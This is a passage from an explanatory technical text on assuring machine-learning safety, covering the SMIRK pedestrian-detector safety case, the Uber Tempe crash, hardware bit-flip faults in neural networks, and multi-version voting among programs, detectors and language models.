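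The simulator generated all the images. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scenarios, at different speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes, including a cone and a cube, represented objects for which the car should not brake. The researchers used three of the human figures for training and two for internal tests. They kept the other three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker) for final verification by engineers who had not helped develop the model.

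### One requirement, from hazard to evidence

A workshop identified two hazards in SMIRK. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, that person may die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something harmless (*ghost braking*), the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of preventing it.

To address the hazard of missed pedestrians, the researchers required the component to identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. They turned this requirement into several numerical limits, including that the component may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. To support that limit, they required the data to include every type of pedestrian in the operating domain, and they listed male road workers as one type. The evidence is the component's performance on 208,884 verification images.

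| Requirement | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 metres | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues report that the component met all the requirements in verification. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and it was also fast enough.

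The detector alone produced too many false positives, so the safety case depends on the out-of-distribution check. Within 80 metres, the check reduced false positives from 330 to 23. Some of these were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, so they would not have caused ghost braking. But the check also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of men, and the only man in the verification data is the road worker. Each pedestrian figure appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, which implies that SMIRK missed the worker in 8% or 9% of his images, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. His work clothes may have looked too different from those of the three figures in the training data.

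Borg and colleagues checked separately whether the detector met the limits for children, the group they considered most troublesome, and it did. They report no such test for the road worker. Once SMIRK rejects an object as anomalous, it continues to treat it as anomalous, so wrongly rejecting a person once can stop the car from braking for them in later images.

The last row of the table shows another problem. The specification requires 99% of sequences to have no more than one miss, so only 1% may have more. The test results use a limit of 3% instead. The complete component's 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit, and the paper does not explain why the limits differ.

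### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers also tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time, including in four scenarios with the road worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hit her at almost full speed, and even a perfect detector would not have helped.

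SMIRK never braked for a plain shape, and it passed again when Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with small random changes. These results are encouraging, but even if the testers had drawn the scenarios at random, 25 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

Borg and colleagues argue that they have enough evidence that SMIRK's learned component is safe within its operating domain, but they insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They tested it on simulated roads, which contain only what programmers put there, so the detector never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a bush, a road sign or a deer. All the human figures had the same radar signature and all the non-human shapes had another, and the researchers acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, some of them found that very similar driving tests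 could give considerably different results in two simulators.

They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change the most. Much of the evidence would therefore have to be new.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's last seconds in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

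| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
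| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software predicted an object's movement partly from the object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. Herzberg's classification kept changing, though never to pedestrian, so the software repeatedly lost the positions that showed her walking steadily towards the car's lane.

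At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, but it held back its emergency response for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gradually, as Uber had designed it to do in that situation. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

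The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was in control, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

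### What a better detector would have changed

A detector that classified Herzberg consistently would have given the software several seconds of unbroken tracking. A car travelling at 44 miles per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, so a decision to brake three seconds before impact would have left enough room to stop.

Even if the software had correctly labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, that might not have been enough. According to the NTSB, Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software would not have predicted that she would enter the road until it had tracked her doing so.

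Uber could also have fixed the tracking without improving the detector. The lidar was locating Herzberg from 5.2 seconds before impact. If the software had kept her earlier positions when her label changed, it could have calculated that she was crossing, whether it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. Uber made this change after the crash, along with others. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The test was favourable because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

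Other changes would have helped even with the same detector and tracking. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to about 18 miles per hour, assuming the brakes took effect immediately. The factory braking might have prevented the collision. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

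If Uber had improved only its detector, it would still have been relying on a distracted operator the next time the detector failed. The hazard analysis in SMIRK's safety case also relies on a human, treating a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. That may be reasonable for a driver who is steering the car, but it is much less so for someone who has sat through hours of uneventful automated driving. A safety case for Uber's car would therefore have needed evidence that its operators were watching the road.

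### Looking for reasons the argument fails

People who write a safety case usually want approval for the system, and they start from the claim that it is safe. This encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to interpret doubtful results in its favour. The change from 1% to 3% in SMIRK's tests may be a slip, but a reviewer who expects the system to pass is less likely to notice it.

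One remedy is to search for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would be a defeater. For SMIRK, one defeater is that the driver may be looking away when the system misses someone. Another is that the out-of-distribution check may reject people wearing clothes that did not appear in the training data.

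Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without explaining why they accepted or dismissed one. They warn that this makes audits easier to game. They derived 16 criteria for a good record and designed a standard card that covers who raised the defeater, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team responded.

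A card for SMIRK's road worker would identify the out-of-distribution check as the affected part and give the number of missed images. It would describe the response, perhaps adding road workers to the training data, and the remaining risk from other unfamiliar clothing. It would also state when to revisit the problem, such as after retraining. The card should keep objections the team rejected, because a later reviewer may disagree or the system may have changed.

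The cards make known defeaters harder to forget, but someone still has to think of each defeater first. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but have not tested them with users, so nobody yet knows whether teams that use them find more faults.

### How much confidence to put in a safety case

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a way to separate the safety argument from the reasons for trusting it. For each step of the argument, engineers ask whether the description of the setting is valid, the evidence is sound, and the conclusion follows. They also list the remaining doubts and explain why these are small enough to accept.

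Engineers can answer only some of these questions with numbers. SMIRK's 3.2% miss rate comes from tens of thousands of images, so a standard calculation would give it a narrow margin of error. But the images show only three human figures in one simulator, and the calculation does not measure how well those figures represent people on real roads. The paper treats representativeness as a matter of the evidence's *validity* and the margin of error as a matter of its *integrity*. It also describes a deeper uncertainty, in which engineers know too little about a system's structure to assign reliable probabilities.

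Some researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole safety case. If a case has ten independent steps, all of which must hold, and engineers are 95% sure of each, their confidence in the conclusion is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This shows how small doubts accumulate in a long argument, but the 95% is itself a judgement, and the steps are rarely independent. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* objects that more sophisticated methods also need someone to supply reliable starting values.

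Paterson and colleagues recommend combining quantitative evidence with qualitative argument, continuing to revise both after the system enters use, and monitoring the system throughout its life. They note that engineers still lack agreed ways to set precise safety metrics for learned components, to justify data requirements on safety grounds, and to check that old evidence still applies.

Some assumptions are easier to monitor. Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operator, so supervisors could have checked how often operators were watching the road, but according to the NTSB, they rarely reviewed the recordings.

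## Neural networks on faulty chips

A proof about a neural network applies to an aircraft or a car only if the chip on board computes the same function the engineers analysed. Chips occasionally make mistakes, so engineers also want evidence for the fault-tolerance claim. In its strictest form, this claim is that the function gives the same answer even when the hardware errs. Researchers test the claim by causing errors on purpose. Most of these errors don't change the network's answer, but some single-bit errors can make the network useless.

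### Faults with and without an alarm

A *transient fault* happens once, as when a high-energy particle strikes a memory cell and flips a bit. The cell still works, and the error disappears when the program next writes to it. A *permanent fault* is a lasting defect, such as a worn-out connection. Some defects cause errors only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so a chip with one may still pass its tests.

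Any of these faults can crash the program, which the rest of the car can detect. They can also cause *silent data corruption*, a wrong result with no alarm. For example, the pedestrian function could miss a pedestrian and report an empty road in the usual format and at the usual time.

### What a flip does to 0.5

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction:

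value = ± (1 + F) × 2^(E − 127)

Here E is the whole number that the exponent bits represent, and F is the fraction, between 0 and 1. The number 0.5 equals 1 × 2⁻¹, so F is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits changes E to 11111110, or 254, and the value to 2¹²⁷.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
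| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ (practically 0) |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Of the 32 possible flips, 31 change the number by at most 1. Each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs, so a change that small in one weight usually has little effect on the final answer. The remaining flip produces a number so large that it outweighs everything else in the sum, and later layers pass the error on.

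The same is true of most weights in a trained network, because they usually lie between −1 and 1. The highest exponent bit of every number in that range is 0, so flipping it makes the number enormous. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only brings the number closer to zero.

### Breaking one bit at a time

In a *fault injection* experiment, researchers run a network normally and record its answer. They then run it again on the same input, flipping one bit at a chosen place and moment, and compare the two answers. They repeat this thousands of times to measure what share of faults changes the answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes three levels at which researchers can flip the bit: in the network's weights and intermediate values, in the chip's instructions, or in its individual registers. Injecting faults into instructions is a compromise between accuracy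 and speed.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, simulated four image classifiers running on a chip designed for neural networks. They injected 3,000 random faults into each component, one per run, and counted a corruption whenever the network's top answer changed, in one case from truck to bird.

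The result depended heavily on the number format. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, 0.38% of faults in the arithmetic circuits changed the top answer of AlexNet, a well-known classifier. With a format that covers evenly spaced values up to about two million, 7.19% did. The rate was 240 times lower with a similar format that stops at 32, because a flipped bit can't produce a value above that limit. Networks also discard many errors. Some layers keep only the largest value in each small area of the image, and ReLUs replace negative values with 0. In AlexNet, more than 80% of the faults had disappeared by the last layer.

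These percentages can support claims about very rare failures without the impossible amounts of testing that such claims would otherwise need. The rate of wrong answers caused by faults is

flips per hour × share of flips that change the answer

Engineers estimate how often bits flip from measurements of memory chips, and how often a flip changes the network's answer by fault injection. Li and colleagues expected about 126 flips per billion hours in the simulated chip's main buffer. In AlexNet, 0.16% of those flips would change the answer, or about 0.2 per billion hours. In ConvNet, a much smaller network, 69.7% would, or about 87 per billion hours. The strictest level of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows fewer than 10 failures per billion hours for the entire chip.

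In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues looked for the worst damage a flipped bit could do rather than the average. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. On eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight. Doing the same for a network with 138 million weights would have taken 942 days, so for the largest networks they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the highest exponent bit of each.

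In 18 of the 19 networks tested, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. ReLUs protect many of the other weights by turning a hugely negative sum into 0. The remaining network had units that let negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable. All 19 networks had at least one weight where flipping a single bit destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. In the five networks where the two flip directions were compared, every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1.

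These results are consistent with the low percentages from random injection. If 42% of the weights are vulnerable and each has one dangerous bit out of 32, a random flip has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective, collects estimates from several studies, which mostly range from 0.1% to 1.6%. However, someone who can choose which bit to flip can almost always find one that does serious damage.

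Engineers who want to protect a network can search for those bits too. Flipping a higher bit generally does more damage, so once a search finds a bit that is harmless to flip, it can skip the lower ones. BinFI, a tool based on this idea, found 99.56% of the safety-critical bits.

### Errors in a language model's answer

A language model produces one token at a time and uses each token as input for the next, so an early error can alter everything that follows. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming. They turned off the random sampling that chatbots normally use, because it can change the answer even without a fault, and they needed to attribute any change to the fault.

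The models were most vulnerable to errors while processing the prompt and producing the first token. Layers that reduce the size of the data amplified errors, while layers that expand it weakened them. In the early layers, the models sometimes recovered from an error without help.

Huang and colleagues propose, among other protections, generating the first token twice and comparing the results before continuing. In a 500-token answer, this repeats only one of the 500 generation steps. The comparison would not detect an error in the stored representation of the prompt if both attempts used the same copy.

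### Faults during training

A fault during training can change the learned function itself. If the altered weights go into every car, each car's chip can compute the altered function without error and still give the wrong answer.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, so such faults are common. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions due to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

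Most researchers inject artificial faults, but Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. Their software made all healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference had to come from a fault.

On the worst server, about 2.9% of the values leaving the attention layers were wrong, while several other servers made no errors in that test. Faults altered the *gradient*, the set of corrections that training applies to the weights, by at most 5.1% in any one step. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the error on the training data looked almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the models' weights grew steadily more different.

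They also trained an existing model with 7 billion parameters to answer reading-comprehension questions. The version trained on a healthy server got 90.8% right. Models from fourteen of the fifteen faulty servers scored between 89.7% and 90.8%, and disagreed with the healthy version on at most 6.2% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server caused more disagreement, 6.7%. The remaining faulty server's model scored zero because a fault caused a sudden jump in its error near the end of training.

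Training usually survives these faults when judged by average accuracy. The strict claim fails, however, because most of the faulty servers produced a different function from the healthy one. Evidence about the healthy model's individual answers would not carry over to a model with a different function, even if both had the same score. A test before release would catch the model that scored zero, but it might miss a change that affects only rare cases.

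Two later groups used artificial faults to look for ways to limit the damage without much extra computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, check for suspicious weight updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the calculations that determine where attention goes had lasting effects. They repeat those calculations and monitor or rescale other values, which slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%. With these measures, the training of two small models stayed close to a run without faults.

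### Error-correcting memory and deliberate flips

*Error-correcting memory* stores extra check bits alongside the data. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, an eighth more memory, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Three or more flipped bits in the same group can escape detection, or the memory may "correct" them to another wrong value.

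Error-correcting memory protects only stored data. If an arithmetic circuit calculates a wrong number, the memory stores that number with check bits that match it, so the error goes undetected. Ma and colleagues therefore consider it ineffective against silent corruption during computation. It can also add a lot of overhead for the many small buffers inside a specialised chip.

Attackers can cause bit flips on purpose. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program corrupts nearby memory that it has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first such attack on the memory of Nvidia graphics processors, the chips that run most large networks. The attack reduced the accuracy of the tested models by up to 80%.

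According to *GPUThor* (2026), error correction was enough to stop the four earlier attacks on graphics memory, because they caused only tens of bit flips in each memory bank. *GPUThor* describes a stronger attack on processors with error correction switched on. Error correction is still worth using, but operators can no longer assume it is a complete defence. Keeping untrusted programs off the machine also helps, though this is harder in a shared data centre than in a car.

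### Computing the answer twice

The most direct protection against computing errors is to run the network twice and compare the results. With three runs, the system can take the majority answer and continue. The repeated runs double or triple the computation, which Li and colleagues consider too much for many systems that must respond in real time. The comparison also misses an error if the runs read the same corrupted weight or a permanent defect affects them in the same way. It can reveal only hardware errors, because every run uses the same learned function.

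Engineers can use less extra chip area by protecting only the bits where errors are most dangerous. A *latch* is a small circuit that holds one bit during a calculation. Tripling a latch takes 3.5 times the area and makes failures about a million times rarer. Li and colleagues calculated that concentrating stronger latches on the most dangerous bits would make latch failures 100 times rarer, with 20% to 25% more latch area.

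After finding that checks that need less computation were unreliable, Ma and colleagues suggest using an extra set of chips during training to repeat the work of one group of chips at each step and compare the gradients. In a hypothetical system with 100 groups, the extra set would add 1% to the hardware and check each group once every 100 steps. This would soon detect a persistent fault, but most one-off errors would go undetected.

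### Checking a matrix product with sums

Networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and a *checksum* can test such a product without repeating it. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check has three steps:

1. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply A by these totals: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
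3. Add up each row of C. The totals should match, and they do: 19 + 22 = 41, and 43 + 50 = 93.

If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93. A similar check on the columns predicts totals of 62 and 72, but the second column now adds up to 80. The wrong entry must therefore be where the second row and second column meet, and the program can correct it by subtracting 8.

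For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the row check needs only one extra multiplication for every 4,096 in the product. Because of rounding, the two totals rarely match exactly, so the check has to allow small differences and misses errors smaller than that tolerance.

When Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their 15 servers, the check raised frequent alarms on only one. They suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, or occurred outside the matrix products. The check also changed how hard the chips worked, which may have made errors less frequent. They had to use 32-bit arithmetic because the check raised false alarms on healthy servers in the less precise 16-bit format often used for training.

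### Limiting the values and training for faults

The bit flips that ruin a network produce enormous numbers, so engineers can limit the values that pass between layers. Hong and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. They also tried storing the weights as 8-bit integers, so that a single flip can change a weight by at most 128.

| Network and protection | Vulnerable weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
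| Small digit reader, retrained with a limit of 6 | 50.2% → 1.4% | 98.1% → 98.2% |
| AlexNet, limit of 6 without retraining | 47.3% → 2.8% | 56.5% → 39.8% |
| AlexNet, limit set for each layer | 47.3% → 5.3% | 56.5% → 56.5% |
| VGG-16, limit set for each layer | 41.1% → 12.1% | 64.3% → 64.3% |
| Larger digit reader, 8-bit weights | 49.0% → 0% | 99.2% → 99.0% |

In AlexNet, the limit of 6 cut off many legitimate values. Setting each layer's limit to the largest value seen there in normal use avoided this but left more weights vulnerable.

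Li and colleagues used similar limits to raise an alarm. They recorded the normal range of values in each layer, added a 10% margin, and flagged anything outside it. The alarm detected 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer. About 10% of all injected faults were harmless but also set it off. If 1% of faults change the answer, there are about ten unnecessary alarms for every useful one. Each alarm only requires repeating the calculation. A later version called Ranger automatically brings extreme values back into the normal range, which makes networks 3 to 50 times more resilient, with no reported loss of accuracy.

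These limits come from sample inputs, so an unusual but genuine scene might exceed them. The alarm is also of little use with number formats that have a narrow range. Flips cause far fewer wrong answers in these formats, but the harmful flips produce values that look normal.

In *fault-aware training*, engineers expose the network to errors while it learns, so that its answers depend less on any single value. *ReaLM* (2025), which develops a lower-overhead checksum for language models, describes this approach as too resource-intensive to be practical. Retraining also produces a new function, so engineers have to repeat any proofs and tests done on the old one. The training covers only the kinds of errors the engineers chose.

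### How much the resilience claim is worth

Every resilience figure depends on the *fault model*, the researchers' description of which faults occur, where and how often. A random bit flip in the 138-million-weight network has about a 1% chance of doing serious damage, while a well-chosen one is almost certain to. Anyone who cites the 1% figure in a safety case therefore has to explain why nobody can choose which bit flips.

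*ReaLM* leaves out permanent faults because they are relatively easy to detect, and memory faults because error correction can handle them. But permanent faults are not always easy to detect. Some of the servers that Ma and colleagues studied passed their initial checks and started to fail only after use in training. One server made errors at every step in one experiment but very few in another, apparently because the second put less load on its chips. The attack in *GPUThor* challenges the assumption that error correction can handle memory faults.

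A guard on separate hardware depends less on the fault model, because it can block a dangerous output whatever caused it. The guard's own chip can also fail, but the guard is usually a much smaller program, so running it two or three times is practical. This is a good argument for system-level assurance wherever the guard can recognise the danger by itself. Where the safety argument relies on a proof about the network, engineers still need to protect the network's hardware. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, cover networks with particular weights, so they no longer apply to a network once a fault flips a single bit in its weights.

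Even perfect protection against hardware faults doesn't correct the learned function's own mistakes. Fault injection experiments treat the network's output on working hardware as the correct answer. If a detector normally mistakes a wheelchair user for a lamp post, repeating that mistake counts as correct, and a bit flip that changed the answer to "pedestrian" would count as a corruption. The network's own mistakes are also far more frequent than hardware errors. A chip at the limit of 10 failures per billion hours gives a wrong answer because of a fault about once in 100 million hours, while the camera network with 99% accuracy described earlier makes about a thousand mistakes an hour on a fault-free chip.

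## Several models voting on one answer

Running one network three times and taking the majority answer can correct a faulty chip's errors, but all three runs will repeat any mistake the network has learned. Correcting those mistakes requires several networks that make different mistakes. If three pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 100, independently of each other, at least two will miss the same person only about three times in 10,000. That gain depends on independence, which researchers first tested in the 1980s on programs written by people.

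### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. All of them run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers were using two-program variants by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

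Advocates assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each version's 241 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure.

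Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if they had failed independently at the measured rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. An Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where one Virginia program failed.

Some programs contained the same mistake. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code.

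### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

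In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The UCLA study's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. Results from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

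The critics may have been right that a better process reduces shared failures, but they had no data to show it. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their opponents suggested. They didn't conclude that voting is useless, only that failures were not independent for the problem they studied and that reliability predictions which assume independence may be far too optimistic.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

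Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that teams might write from a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is a measure of how difficult x is. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with a probability equal to the mean of θ. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

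P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the squared mean. It therefore holds only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely for any real task.

Suppose one input in ten is hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01%. But on a hard input, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. They therefore both fail on 0.1% of all inputs, ten times as many as under independence. In the formula, the squared mean is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0009.

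The two programs in this example are not connected, and they fail independently on any given input. But if one has failed, the input must have been hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Voting still helps here. A majority of three programs fails on 0.28% of inputs, compared with 1% for a single program, although the rate would be 0.03% if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a larger example in which a single program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs. Using five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, when five would have been enough with independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable to them.

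Voting can also do harm. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program gets it wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. With many more versions, a wrong answer on that input is almost certain. Across all inputs, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs that most programs get wrong as versions are added, sometimes rising toward it. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions did best and adding more made the system worse, though still better than a single version.

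### Detectors that vote on images

A common way to get several versions of a learned function is a *deep ensemble*, in which engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), a proposal for systems of voting models, says that the networks in such an ensemble make independent errors. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to doubt this. If the training images contain almost no wheelchairs, images of wheelchair users are hard inputs for every network in the ensemble.

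In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how much different detectors overlap, using images from a driving simulator. One set-up ran five different networks on the same camera image, and the other ran a single network on images from five cameras spaced 30 cm apart.

They calculated two figures for each set-up. *Coverage* is roughly the share of objects that at least one version gets right, and *certainty* is the share that all versions get right. Suppose two detectors are run on an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then two thirds and certainty is one third. The reliability of any voting rule must lie between certainty and coverage.

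| | One network, one camera | Five networks, one camera | One network, five cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80.6% | 95.6% | 90.3% |
| Certainty | 80.6% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Mean average precision after a majority vote | 0.522 | 0.559 | 0.374 |

Using different networks improved coverage more than moving the camera did. Majority voting made the five-camera system perform worse than the central camera alone, partly because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre.

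The gain from using different networks is smaller than it looks. The best of the five scored 0.588 alone, which was better than the vote of all five, though a vote of four reached 0.609. High coverage means that at least one version usually had the right answer, but a voting rule cannot identify which one.

Combining similar networks helped least. Pairs from the YOLO family, which includes SMIRK's detector, had coverage of about 85%, while the best pair of differently designed networks reached 93%.

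The voting rule matters as much as the choice of versions. A car that brakes when any detector reports a pedestrian will miss fewer people but brake unnecessarily more often. Requiring every detector to agree has the opposite effect, and could make the car miss more people than its best detector would alone.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

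| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that wrong options are equally plausible. They rarely are, so some of the agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. Shared errors weaken a voting system whatever their cause. If three models give three different wrong answers, the system can at least detect the disagreement, but if two choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

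Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Shared errors also make the common practice of using one model to grade another less reliable, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

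*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models that answered the same legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

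### AI agents repeat the 1986 experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

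Changing the programming language did not remove the shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both sometimes failed, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one enclosing them.

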